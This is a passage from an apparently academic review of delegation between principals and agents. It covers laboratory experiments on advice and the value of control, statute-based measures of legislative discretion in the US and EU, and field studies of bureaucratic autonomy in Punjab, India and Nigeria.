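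Alexander and Holloway treat ability as fixed in their model, and they contrast this with Gailmard and Patty's later book, *Learning While Governing*, in which officials who care enough about policy become competent over time. In the book, job protection lets these officials act on what they know instead of trying to please politicians. In Alexander and Holloway's model, protection gets an opponent to work even though he has no interest in the policy and no discretion over it. But it would not be enough to get him to spend years becoming an expert, because he can satisfy a monitor without learning anything that is worthwhile only over a long career.

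## Laboratory experiments on delegation and advice

The models assume that a biased official misleads the minister whenever he gains from it, and that the minister anticipates this and delegates the decision to him. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying people to play the two roles. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the bias and knows the state of the world, and so can see exactly when the official lies.

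### Do principals delegate when it pays?

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, let principals choose between fully delegating a decision and keeping it after hearing the agent's cheap talk. In one of their two games, the principal does worse by delegating than by keeping the decision, even if the agent's messages are uninformative. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told the truth.

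In the other game, theory predicts that the agent's messages will be worthless and that the principal does better by delegating than by guessing, as in Dessein's result for moderate bias. Principals delegated more often than not, but a noticeable minority kept the decision, and some of their agents sent them useful information.

Lai and Lim explain this with a *level-k* model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. In a simple version, an agent at the bottom level tells the truth. A principal one step up believes him, and an agent one step above her exploits her trust. A principal who doubts that her agent is fully strategic has good reason to ask him for advice. Such principals were right in the experiment, since agents did pass on information. The principals delegated too little by the standard of the theory, but this is less clear given how the agents actually behaved.

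Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof added the option of delegating within limits. Their experiment at the University of Amsterdam had 466 subjects across two waves. A manager and a worker have to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker sees which of four states applies. In three of the states, both want the same project, which pays each 80 or 100 points. In the fourth, A pays the manager 120 and the worker 10, C pays the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B is a compromise that pays each 80.

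The experimenters varied how likely this conflict was. Subjects played 20 rounds in which the manager had to decide after hearing a message, and 20 in which she had to delegate but could rule projects out. Managers could choose between the two arrangements only after playing both.

| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the conflict state | 25% | 40% | 60% |
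| Projects the manager should permit if she delegates | A, B and C | A and B | A only |
| How often managers permitted that number of projects | 66% | 64% | 42% |
| Average number of projects permitted | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| How often managers delegated when they had a choice | 37% | 35% | 29% |

Managers gave workers more freedom when their interests were closer, as the discretion version of the ally principle predicts, but they did not delegate significantly more often. When the experimenters removed the option to rule out projects, managers delegated in only 15% of rounds at medium alignment and 6% at weak alignment. Being able to set limits therefore made them much more willing to delegate. Strong and weak alignment never appeared in the same wave, so the safest comparisons are with medium alignment, which appeared in both waves.

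The low delegation rates are not necessarily mistakes. Theory makes no clear prediction, because advice can work in more than one way. When the worker recommends C, the manager cannot tell whether C is best for both of them or only for him. If she sometimes responds by choosing A, a worker in the conflict state who recommends C risks getting only 10 points, so he may recommend the compromise, B, instead. At strong alignment, this kind of advice is worth about 74 points a round to the manager, compared with 72.5 for full delegation and 67.5 for the less informative kind of advice that theory also allows. Delegation can't induce the worker to compromise in this way, because when he makes the decision himself, he doesn't risk the manager choosing A.

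The manager also doesn't know in a given round whether the worker shares her interests. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), like Ottaviani, found in *Communication Breakdown* that such uncertainty can favour advice. Lai and Lim's second game is therefore the cleaner evidence that some people delegate less than is optimal in theory.

### Advice is more honest than the theory predicts

In the Amsterdam experiment, workers nearly always told the truth when interests were aligned. When interests conflicted, they admitted it in only 2% of cases at strong alignment, 7% at medium and 12% at weak. Otherwise they lied, usually by claiming that B or C was best for both sides.

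At strong alignment, a manager who followed every message would have earned about 81 points a round from workers who behaved like this. Full delegation would have earned her about 75, allowing for the workers who chose the compromise even when free to take C. But managers were too suspicious: when a worker argued for C, managers chose it only half the time and usually chose A otherwise, which lowered their expected earnings to about 75 as well. Managers gained significantly more by asking than by delegating only at medium alignment. At weak alignment, they would have done better to ignore the workers and choose A every time.

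The theory did worst in that last case. It predicts that when alignment is weak, the manager always chooses A, so the worker has no reason to say anything meaningful. But workers told the truth in the three states where interests were aligned, and managers often acted on what they said.

One explanation is that a few trusting managers can change how everyone else behaves. Suppose one manager in ten believes whatever she hears and the rest always choose A. A worker who knows that B is best for both sides gets 100 points if the manager chooses B and nothing if she chooses A. Telling the truth then earns him 10 points on average, while pretending that A is best earns him nothing. So even a selfish worker tells the truth when B is best for both, and his messages become informative to sceptical managers too.

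Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof find the pattern of messages consistent with this explanation, but their direct evidence for it is weak. At the end of each session, subjects played a separate game in which one person always gained by overstating a number. About a third of the workers never lied in that game, and nearly half of the managers always believed what they heard. Yet workers who lied little there were not significantly more honest in the main experiment, and managers who were more trusting there were only slightly more trusting in the main experiment. In an earlier version, *Communication versus (restricted) delegation* (2016), they had attributed the results to neither an aversion to lying nor credulity.

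Workers' openness also depended on what they were allowed to say. At medium alignment, workers who could only make statements about the state were open about a conflict in 15.7% of cases, compared with 2.5% for workers who could only recommend a project or decline to do so. A self-serving recommendation is easier to defend than a false statement of fact, which is plainly a lie. This suggests that a minister might learn a little more by asking for a forecast of the river than by asking how high to build.

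Other experiments find more honesty than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite a 2006 experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang that used Crawford and Sobel's set-up, in which the adviser nearly always has a reason to distort the truth. Zhang and Bayer (2022), in *Delegation Based on Cheap Talk*, cite an analysis of 90 studies in which people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, had two biased committee members advise a legislature and found that their advice improved its decisions, though less when their biases were more extreme.

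### How honest advice weakens the case for delegating

In Kartik's model, asking for advice can work better than delegating if advisers dislike lying enough. A version of the flood example in which some officials are honest shows how much honesty might be needed for advice to work better.

Suppose the official's bias is 0.1, so the minister loses 0.01 by delegating. Half of all officials report the right height, and the other half report the height they want, which is 0.1 too high. She cannot tell them apart, so she subtracts 0.05 from every report. Her barrier is then 0.05 too high or too low, and she loses 0.0025, a quarter of what she would lose by delegating.

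However, the dishonest officials may notice the discount and exaggerate more, in which case she has to subtract more. Away from the ends of the range, this settles when they exaggerate by 0.2 and she subtracts 0.1. The dishonest officials then get exactly the barrier they want, the honest ones get one that is 0.1 too low, and the minister loses 0.01, the same as if she had delegated. With these numbers, asking is better than delegating if more than half of officials are honest, or if the others are slow to respond to her discount.

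The case for asking officials doesn't depend on everyone being honest, but it is weaker if dishonest officials learn quickly. The Amsterdam results come from the last 10 of 20 rounds, so subjects had some time to learn, though much less than officials have over a career in a ministry.

Free conversation may help as well. In *Managerial leadership, truth-telling, and efficient coordination*, Brandts and Cooper (2025) compared managers who imposed a decision on their agents, managers who delegated, and managers who delegated but offered advice. The agents had information that the manager needed and a reason to misreport it. The only arrangement that did better than settling for a safe outcome was for the manager to chat freely with the agents and then make the decision herself. The agents rarely lied to her in these chats. Most of the experiments above allowed only fixed messages, so they may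 understate how much a principal can learn by talking to her agent.

### Keeping authority at a loss

Principals might also keep a decision because they like being in charge. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority* with a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal can first give her authority to the agent. Each player then chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that that player will learn what the available projects are worth.

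As in the model, delegating is profitable when the agent's favourite project is also worth a lot to the principal, but the subjects delegated in only about 40% of these cases. They hadn't underestimated how hard the agent would work, and in most cases delegating would have been profitable even at the effort they expected from him.

Fehr and colleagues attribute much of this reluctance to a dislike of being overruled. After delegating, some principals learned which project was best for them and then saw the agent choose a different one, while others learned nothing. The same project paid a principal the same amount in either case, but those who had been overruled were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing.

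A further treatment supports this explanation. In it, a principal who delegated could never become informed, so the agent could not overrule her. Principals delegated significantly more often in this treatment than in one where delegating was more profitable but they could be overruled.

Being overruled may hurt because of regret. Suppose a principal would choose an effort of 60 if she kept authority but chooses only 30 after delegating. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and she becomes informed if her effort is at least that number. If an effort of 30 was enough, 60 would have been enough too. So a principal who is informed and overruled knows that she could have had her favourite project if she had kept authority. She can avoid this regret by not delegating, or by delegating and making no effort to become informed.

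In a lecture on the same research, Fehr (2010) had pointed to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, because more loss-averse subjects held on to authority more. The two explanations are similar, and both imply that a principal would delegate more readily if she never learned what she had missed.

Authority also affected effort more than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Those in charge made more effort than was profitable, while between 30% and 50% of subordinates, depending on the treatment, made none, although a little effort would nearly always have been profitable. This strengthens one argument for delegating, because an agent without authority may learn even less than the model predicts. It also adds a drawback, because the principal may stop making an effort once she has delegated.

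### Measuring the value of control

A principal may refuse to delegate because she likes control, distrusts the agent, dislikes risk or cares about how the money is shared. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate the value of control from the other reasons.

The subjects played ten delegation games. In each game, whoever holds the right to decide picks one of two versions of a project and an effort level that determines the chance of success. The principal names the minimum effort at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent has chosen at least that much effort, he gets the right to decide; otherwise, she keeps it. She doesn't have to guess how hard he will work, because whether she delegates depends on the effort he has chosen.

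At that minimum, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounts to a lottery with known payoffs and a known chance of success. Later in the experiment, she puts a money value on each lottery, with no mention of delegation or the agent. If she cared only about the payoffs, she would value the two lotteries equally.

Suppose a subject treats keeping control and delegating as equally good in the delegation game, but values the lottery she gets by keeping control at 60 points and the one she gets by delegating at 70. Being in control must then be worth 10 points to her. On average, Bartling and colleagues' subjects valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, and most put a positive value on control.

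The method cannot distinguish a taste for control from anything else that makes a principal demand too much effort, such as a mistake about her own indifference point. The same people tended to put a high value on control in all ten games, which suggests a stable preference, although a consistent misunderstanding of the task might produce the same pattern.

A premium of this size could change many decisions. In the Amsterdam game with strong alignment, full delegation is worth only about 7% more to the manager than the less informative kind of advice, so a manager who wanted 16.7% more to give up control would keep the decision even if she expected poor advice. But liking control probably wasn't the main reason managers kept the decision in that experiment. Managers who had earned more by delegating in the earlier rounds were more likely to delegate later, while questionnaire answers about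 control, power and authority did not predict who delegated.

Bartling and colleagues also found that subjects valued control more when more was at stake and when the principal's and agent's interests were more closely aligned. The second finding fits poorly with the ally principle, because subjects demanded the largest premium for giving up control when delegating should benefit them most.

### What people like about control

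People might value control because they like having power over others, dislike depending on them, or want to do things themselves. Ferreira and colleagues tried to separate these motives in experiments in France and Japan, reported in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*. Subjects in both countries valued control for its own sake, which supports the earlier result. The only significant motive was self-reliance, the desire for the outcome to depend on oneself.

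The German doctoral thesis *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) links the value people put on control to a preference for self-determination, and finds no significant role for a dislike of paternalism. When subjects faced losses, however, the value they put on control was also linked to not wanting others to interfere.

These motives may lead ministers to delegate different decisions. A minister who dislikes being overruled may be happy to delegate a subject on which she has no view of her own, while one who values self-reliance may be reluctant to delegate even then. A minister who mainly enjoys power over her staff might be willing to give a decision to an outside body, but the French and Japanese results offer little support for that motive.

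Agents may value control too. Bartling and colleagues point to research showing that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings in exchange for more autonomy at work. If so, discretion could help an agency keep even an official who is a slacker in Gailmard and Patty's sense. But liking control would lead him to become informed only if he also believed that he would get less discretion by staying ignorant.

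Workers in the Amsterdam experiment did not seem to resent limits, although some earlier experiments had found that people punish a principal who restricts them. When C was best for both but the worker could choose only A or B, he could punish the manager by picking A, at a small loss to himself. Workers did so in at most 10% of such cases. On this evidence, a minister need not worry much that a cap will provoke the official into making worse decisions below it.

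### Applying the results to ministers and agencies

Laboratory evidence is most useful for studying honesty. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues (2025) explain that data from real organisations can hardly show whether experts report truthfully. If an official recommends a tall flood barrier, researchers usually cannot find out what he privately believed about the river. In an experiment, they know what information each adviser saw, so they can measure how often advisers lie.

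The rates of lying and delegation are harder to apply elsewhere. In Amsterdam, sessions lasted about two hours, and subjects earned an average of €20 in one wave and €25.60 in the other. The computer matched them anonymously with a new partner each round, so a worker who lied didn't have to face the same manager the next day, as an official would. Having to do so could make real officials more honest. But an official who works for the same minister for years can also learn how she discounts his reports and adjust them accordingly.

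The software in the experiments also prevented a manager from taking back a decision she had delegated, a commitment that real principals often lack. No one had to spend years building expertise, either. The workers in Amsterdam saw the state on a screen, and the subjects in *The Lure of Authority* became informed by choosing a number and paying for it. The latter design tests whether authority motivates effort, but not whether secure tenure and the prospect of discretion would persuade someone to spend a decade learning about flood defences.

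Ministers may also delegate for reasons these games leave out. Some experiments study delegation as a way to shift responsibility for an unpopular choice, which could lead a minister to hand over decisions she would otherwise keep. But people who seek high office may like control more than the average subject does. Bartling and colleagues mention the planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which collapsed in 1998 because their executives could not agree on who would control what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired.

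Legislatures resemble the laboratory setting even less, because their members delegate by voting on a statute. A member who votes to keep a decision away from an agency usually gains only a small share of control over it, so the extra value that individuals place on deciding for themselves may have little effect on how much discretion the law allows.

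## Evidence from statutes: when legislatures delegate

Statutes are a public record of how much discretion a legislature delegated, so researchers can use them to test the ally principle and the uncertainty principle without asking legislators about their motives. To do this, they need to quantify the discretion granted in the legal text and measure how far the executive's aims are from the legislature's.

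Epstein and O'Halloran did this for 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They started from a list of 267 enactments that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled to show that Congress passes about as many important laws when the parties share control of the government as when one party controls it all. Epstein and O'Halloran added the laws of 1991 and 1992 and dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and any law not summarized fully enough in *Congressional Quarterly*.

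### Turning a law into a number

The first step is to count the major provisions in the summary and find the share that give the executive some discretion. This share is the delegation ratio, r. The second step is to check the law for fourteen kinds of procedural constraint, such as an expiry date, a spending limit, a duty to report or consult, a public hearing, or a right of appeal. If k of the fourteen appear, the law's total discretion is

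$$d=r-r\,\frac{k}{14}=r\left(1-\frac{k}{14}\right).$$

Suppose a flood defence law has 40 major provisions and 12 of them delegate a decision to the ministry, so r is 0.30. The law also limits spending, requires an annual report and a public hearing, and lets landowners appeal. These are four of the fourteen constraints, so they reduce discretion by 0.30 × 4/14, or about 0.09, leaving total discretion of about 0.21.

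The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1966 score 0.57. A law would get that score if every major provision delegated authority and six of the 14 constraints appeared (1 − 6/14 ≈ 0.57). The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 scores zero because none of its 80 major provisions delegated authority.

The average law in the sample had 45 major provisions, a delegation ratio of 28.4%, and between four and five of the fourteen constraints. Average total discretion was 18.3%. Nearly four in five laws set rulemaking requirements for the agency beyond those in general administrative law, and more than half required reports. Congress kept a veto over the agency's decisions in only 13% of the laws.

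Only nine laws scored above 0.5, while 25 scored zero. Many of the zeros dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage, and the highest-scoring laws mostly covered health, the environment, defence and foreign policy. Some legal scholars argue that Congress delegates to escape hard choices. Epstein and O'Halloran reply that Congress writes its own rules on taxes and benefits, which are among the most contentious subjects in politics. They explain the pattern by arguing that legislators earn gratitude for giving a particular industry a tax break but not for preventing plane crashes.

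A law can also score zero because there was nothing to delegate, as with the laws that made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday and admitted Alaska to the Union.

### What went with more discretion

Epstein and O'Halloran predicted that Congress would give less discretion to a president of the other party, as the ally principle implies, and more discretion on complex subjects, as the uncertainty principle implies. They also predicted that Congress would delegate more when the responsible committee's preferences differed from those of other members, because committees have to write the details if Congress doesn't delegate.

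They measured complexity mainly by how many hearings a committee held, reasoning that committees hold more hearings when there is more to find out. To measure how far a committee's views were from those of the House, they placed members on a liberal-conservative scale based on their votes. They then compared the middle member of the majority party on the committee with the middle member of that party in the whole House. This shows whether the committee differs from its own party, which isn't quite the same as differing from the House.

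| Change | Estimated effect on total discretion | Estimate divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From unified to divided government | 4 points lower | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Opposition's lead in seats 10 points larger | 1.7 to 1.8 points lower | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Committee further out of line, by one standard deviation | About 2 points higher | 2.6 to 3.8 |
| More committee hearings, by one standard deviation | About 2 points higher | 4.9 |

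All three predictions held. Every estimate is at least two and a half times its standard error, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. Two other measures of complexity, the number of oversight hearings and the breadth of a committee's responsibilities, gave similar results. The House Agriculture Committee is a good example of the committee effect, since it has long represented farmers more than the average House member does, and farm laws gave the executive a good deal of discretion.

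A fall of 4 points is more than a fifth of the average. But scores typically differ from the average by about 16 points, so party control explains only a small part of why one law delegates more than another.

The divided-government result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. All the laws passed by one Congress share the same party control, and the sample covers only 23 Congresses. Discretion was high in the 1960s, when Democrats held both Congress and the presidency, and low in the 1980s, when control was divided, so anything else that changed between those decades could produce the same pattern. There are also exceptions to the pattern, since a Congress controlled by the other party gave Richard Nixon unusually wide discretion in his first term, and a Congress controlled by Jimmy Carter's own party gave him little.

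### Longer laws in US states and parliaments

John Huber and Charles Shipan tested similar ideas across many legislatures in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They measured control by the length of a law. They argue that a longer law on a given subject usually contains more precise instructions and leaves the agency less to decide.

For the United States, they compared state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. The laws covered much the same subject in every state, but party control and legislative resources varied. Laws tended to be longer where the legislature and the governor were opposed, as the discretion version of the ally principle implies, but this depended on the legislature's capacity. Well-paid, professional legislatures could respond to an unfriendly governor by writing more detailed laws, while part-time legislators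 with few staff had the same motive but were less able to act on it.

The ally principle needs qualifying, because a legislature that can't write a better statute may give wide discretion even to an agency it distrusts. Epstein and O'Halloran's formal model leaves out this possibility, since setting a narrow limit in the model takes no more work than setting a wide one.

Huber and Shipan compared labour laws in 19 parliamentary democracies. The government in these systems normally has a majority in parliament, so conflict between legislature and executive takes a different form. When several parties govern together, one party controls each ministry, and the others may worry about what its minister will do with a vague law. Laws were longer under coalition and minority governments than under single-party majority governments, and longer in common-law countries such as Britain than in countries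 with comprehensive legal codes.

Length is a cruder measure than Epstein and O'Halloran's, because a long law could consist mostly of grants of power to an agency. But it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which provisions matter, and the findings on party conflict are in the same direction with either measure.

### The European Union's choice of agent

In the European Union (EU), the Council, made up of national ministers, can leave a law's details to the European Commission, the EU's executive, or to the member states' own administrations. Fabio Franchino studied this choice in 158 major laws adopted between 1958 and 1993, using an index like Epstein and O'Halloran's but with twelve kinds of constraint.

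Franchino found that the Commission received more discretion when the Council could pass a law by qualified majority, and national administrations received more when every government had to agree. A likely reason is that outvoted governments may do a poor job of carrying out a law they opposed, which gives the winning side more reason to give the work to the Commission. The choice also depended on the kind of expertise needed, with the Council relying on national administrations for specialised technical knowledge and on the Commission for more general managerial work. Migliorati (2020), in *Where does implementation lie*, examined later laws and also found that complexity and majority decision-making affect the choice.

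More recent work tests the ally principle without using party control as a stand-in. Pagano, Franchino and Migliorati (2024), in *A Supranational Alliance*, studied EU laws from 1958 to 2019 and found that ideological closeness was a key factor in how much authority the Commission received, as was the involvement of the European Parliament, which they describe as the Commission's ally. An agent's discretion therefore depends on which legislators take part in writing the law, as well as on how far the agent's views are from those of an average legislator.

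### What counting constraints misses

The fourteen constraints in Epstein and O'Halloran's index all count equally, so a duty to send Congress an annual report lowers a law's score as much as a rule that nothing takes effect until Congress approves it. The index also records whether a kind of constraint appears, but not how often.

*Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with an early regulation on transport charges. The Commission could postpone a deadline only after consulting the Council, and could penalise a haulier only after consulting the member states concerned. An index of this kind counts the two duties to consult as one, so the law would get the same score if the Commission could impose penalties without consulting anyone.

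They compare this method with a simple alternative, which divides the total number of constraints by the number of major provisions. The two can give very different answers:

| EU law | Share of the 12 kinds of constraint present | Constraints per major provision |
|---|---|---|
| Directives on nurses and midwives (1977 and 1980) | 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Infrastructure fund (Regulation 1316/2013) | 0.58 | 0.08 |
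| Directive 2013/36 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The directives on nurses and midwives set out the years of schooling and hours of training that other countries had to recognise. These rules constrained national authorities tightly, but they all belong to one of the twelve categories of constraint. Directive 2013/36, by contrast, uses seven of the categories, but only 22 times across its 551 provisions.

Across the EU laws, the correlation between the two measures is 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and only 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. Franchino and colleagues prefer counting every use of a constraint to counting how many of the twelve kinds a law contains. Long laws tend to contain more kinds because they contain more of everything. Counting kinds also means that one coding mistake changes the score by 0.08, however long the law is.

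Their preferred measure also has a weakness: it understates constraints that apply to a whole law. A single expiry date can end all of an agency's powers, yet in a law with 551 provisions it would add less than 0.002 to the score. Franchino and colleagues cite work by Markus Gastinger and Eugénia Heldt that separates constraints on a whole law from those attached to a single power, which seems the better approach.

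The length problem matters for the American results. If divided government leads to longer laws, as Huber and Shipan's evidence suggests, those laws will probably contain more of the fourteen constraints and score lower on discretion. Some of the extra constraints will be real attempts at control, but others may reflect length alone. Longer laws could also explain some of the increase in constraints that Epstein and O'Halloran found after the war, when Congress delegated at a fairly constant rate.

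The formal models define discretion as the width of the range an agent may choose from, and no count of this kind measures that. Epstein and O'Halloran mention a possible law that would let officials set farm price supports anywhere between 60% and 90% of a benchmark called parity, a range like the one in their model. This would count as one delegating provision under the delegation ratio, just as it would if the range ran from zero to 100%. The ratio also gives large and small decisions equal weight, so the power to decide who receives a pension counts the same as the power to decide when to post the cheques.

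The best defence is that these errors probably have little to do with who controls Congress. If so, they add noise to the scores, which makes real effects harder to detect but doesn't create false ones. The exception is length, which may well depend on party control.

### Using computers to read the laws

Coding laws by hand is slow, so most studies have covered only a few hundred major ones. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained a program on Franchino's hand-coded provisions and applied it to every EU directive and regulation from 1958 to 2017. As a test, they trained it on a random tenth of the provisions and reproduced one of the original study's main findings.

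Franchino and colleagues examined the sixteen classifiers that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli had trained to recognise constraints, and found that only five performed well, while three were middling and eight were poor. The classifier for public hearings caught every case, and about seven in ten of the provisions it flagged were correct. Hearings are easier to recognise because EU laws describe them in much the same words each time, while other constraints vary more in their wording or closely resemble one another.

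The classifiers relied on which words appear in a provision, which makes it hard to tell which agent is constrained when two agents share the work. For example, two clauses in a 1962 regulation use nearly the same words but constrain different agents. One requires the Commission to consult a national authority before deciding, and the other requires member states to consult the Commission before acting.

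Franchino and colleagues therefore wrote grammar-based rules to identify the subject of a sentence and what it must or may do. In a first test, their program followed yearly changes in the hand-coded constraints on the Commission quite closely, but it found too many constraints overall, especially on member states. *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts* (Franchino and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws adopted between 1958 and 2019. The approach agreed well with human coders and did better than transformer models, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots.

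### Party labels and important laws

Epstein and O'Halloran used party control as a proxy for the agent's bias, which assumes that members of the same party want similar policies and that the president can steer agencies through appointments. Both assumptions were doubtful for much of the period. Many southern Democrats in the 1950s and 1960s were closer to Republicans than to their own party's presidents, and an agency's career staff may disagree with whoever the president appoints.

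The opposition's share of seats is a finer measure than a divided-or-unified label, but it is still a measure of party. If party is a poor guide to aims, the true effect of a difference in aims could be larger than 4 points, because the estimate includes cases where opponents largely agreed. It could also be smaller if Congress withholds power from a president of the other party to deny him credit, even when it likes his policy. The EU finding on ideological closeness supports the ally principle with a more direct measure, although in a very different political system.

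The sample is also limited to important laws. Legislators have more reason to argue over discretion in a major law than in a routine one, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary legislation, and the averages may differ too. Mayhew chose the laws for a different study, so he didn't select them to fit the theory, but his list includes only laws that Congress passed. When the parties can't agree on how much discretion to give, there may be no law at all, and the sample then omits the cases in which the conflict was worst. Machine coding can extend the evidence to minor laws, but not to bills that failed.

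### The president's veto

In Epstein and O'Halloran's game, the legislature alone decides how much discretion to give. But a US president can veto the law that grants it. Craig Volden's *A Formal Model of the Politics of Delegation in a Separation of Powers System* (2002) adds the veto, which complicates the prediction about divided government.

The earlier numerical example of that game shows why. The legislature's uncertainty, R, is 1, and an old law lets an agency with a bias of 0.1 move policy by up to 0.9. Then a new president takes office and the agency's bias rises to 0.4. The legislature would now like to cut the limit to 0.6, which would reduce its expected loss from 0.131 to 0.117. But a president who shares the agency's preferences would veto the cut, because it would raise the president's own loss from about 0.02 to 0.09. Unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the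 veto, the limit stays at 0.9, which the legislature chose for an agency with a bias of 0.1.

The veto therefore helps a president protect discretion that an agency already has. It helps much less in winning new discretion, because a president who starts with none will usually accept a narrow grant over nothing. Divided government should reduce discretion most clearly in new policy areas, and may have little effect when Congress revises an old law. A regression that mixes the two kinds of law, as Epstein and O'Halloran's does, will tend to understate how much discretion legislators would like to take back.

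A legislature that foresees this can set a time limit on a power. The president then needs a new law to keep the power after it expires, so a veto can't preserve it. Half of the 257 laws had such a limit.

### What a vague law delegates after Loper Bright

Legislatures also delegate by leaving laws unclear, and how much discretion this gives an agency depends on the courts. Under the US Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable. The Court treated the ambiguity as an implied decision by Congress to let the agency choose. An agency could therefore pick whichever reasonable interpretation it preferred, and switch to another under the next president.

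The Court ended this deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The fisheries law did not clearly authorise the rule at issue, which made owners of herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. They may consider the agency's view but may not defer to it just because the wording is ambiguous.

After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still delegate openly by telling an agency to define a term, or by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that plainly leaves room for judgement. The courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given good reasons. *Loper Bright* concerns who settles what an unclear law means. How much power Congress may hand over is a separate question, covered by the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give the agency at least an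 "intelligible principle" to follow.

In the terms of the formal models, an ambiguous law used to let the agency choose from a small range of policies. Now a judge chooses the policy, so Congress in effect delegates the decision to a different agent, who usually knows less about the subject. Congress may welcome this if it distrusts the agency, but if it wants to use the agency's expertise, it has to say so in the statute.

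Whether legislators will do that is harder to predict. The ally principle suggests that Congress will write more open-ended grants of power when it agrees with the president, and more detailed rules when it does not. Huber and Shipan's results suggest that writing detailed rules also takes time and staff. If Congress left a law vague because its members couldn't agree, they may also fail to agree on an express grant of power. The statute datasets described here can't be used to test any of this, since the American one stops in 1992 and the European ones by 2019. The older American scores are also easy to misread. They count provisions that hand over decisions, so they would miss most of the discretion that agencies gained from unclear wording under *Chevron*.

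## Evidence from public administrations: what officials do with more or less discretion

Giving officials discretion by statute may not improve their decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give some officials more discretion than others, or find a rule that already does so, and compare the results.

### Buying supplies in Punjab

Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran an experiment of this kind with about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021). The officers buy ordinary supplies, such as pens and paper, for public offices. A monitor in a separate accounts office must approve most purchases and can delay them by asking for more documents.

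The researchers divided the officers at random into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third got both, and the fourth got neither. Because the goods were standard, the researchers could compare what different officers paid for the same thing. Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without reducing quality, while bonuses did little on average.

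The effects of autonomy and bonuses depended on the monitor. Autonomy cut prices most for officers whose monitors tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. This makes sense, because an officer whose monitor is already prompt gains little from being free of him. Bonuses worked only where the monitor did not cause delays, presumably because an officer who cannot get a purchase approved can do little to earn a bonus.

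The minister in the flood example gives up her own authority when she delegates, but the government of Punjab moved authority from one agent to another. It gained where the first agent had been using that authority badly. The 9% is therefore an average over Punjab's monitors, and a province with better monitors might gain nothing.

Officers with more autonomy also spent more time on procurement, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people work harder when nobody can overrule them. But the extra time led to lower prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

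### Choosing which factories to inspect

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied inspectors in India who normally choose which industrial plants to visit. They worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, but required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

The plants in this group complied only slightly better than the others. Inspections may do little, or the extra ones may have gone to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues favour the second explanation because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

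To separate the two, they built a model in which the regulator has some indication of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. Half the plants got fewer than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

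The regulator chose which plants to inspect well despite poor information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring of pollution would reduce emissions further. When most plants are not extreme violators, even a rough idea of which plants to inspect can help a lot.

The threefold difference comes from the simulations, which assume that the regulator wants to cut pollution as much as possible. The study therefore measures the value of the regulator's information and does not test for bias. If an inspector avoided a friend's factory, in the model it would probably look as if he didn't know the factory was dirty.

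Parole boards also seem to have used their discretion well. Ilyana Kuziemko, in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), found that boards in the US state of Georgia held prisoners longer when they were more likely to reoffend. After the state abolished parole for certain offenders, those prisoners broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more often than prisoners unaffected by the change. Prisoners may behave better when a board can reward them for it. The formal models leave out this benefit of discretion because they assume that the circumstances don't depend on who decides, just as the state of a river doesn't depend on who sets the height of the barrier.

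### Finished and unfinished projects in Nigeria and Ghana

Experiments like the one in Punjab are rare, and most of the evidence on autonomy in government comes from comparing organisations. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined independent engineering assessments of progress on 4,700 Nigerian government projects with a survey of management in the organisations responsible. Completion rates were higher where officials had more autonomy, and lower where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring.

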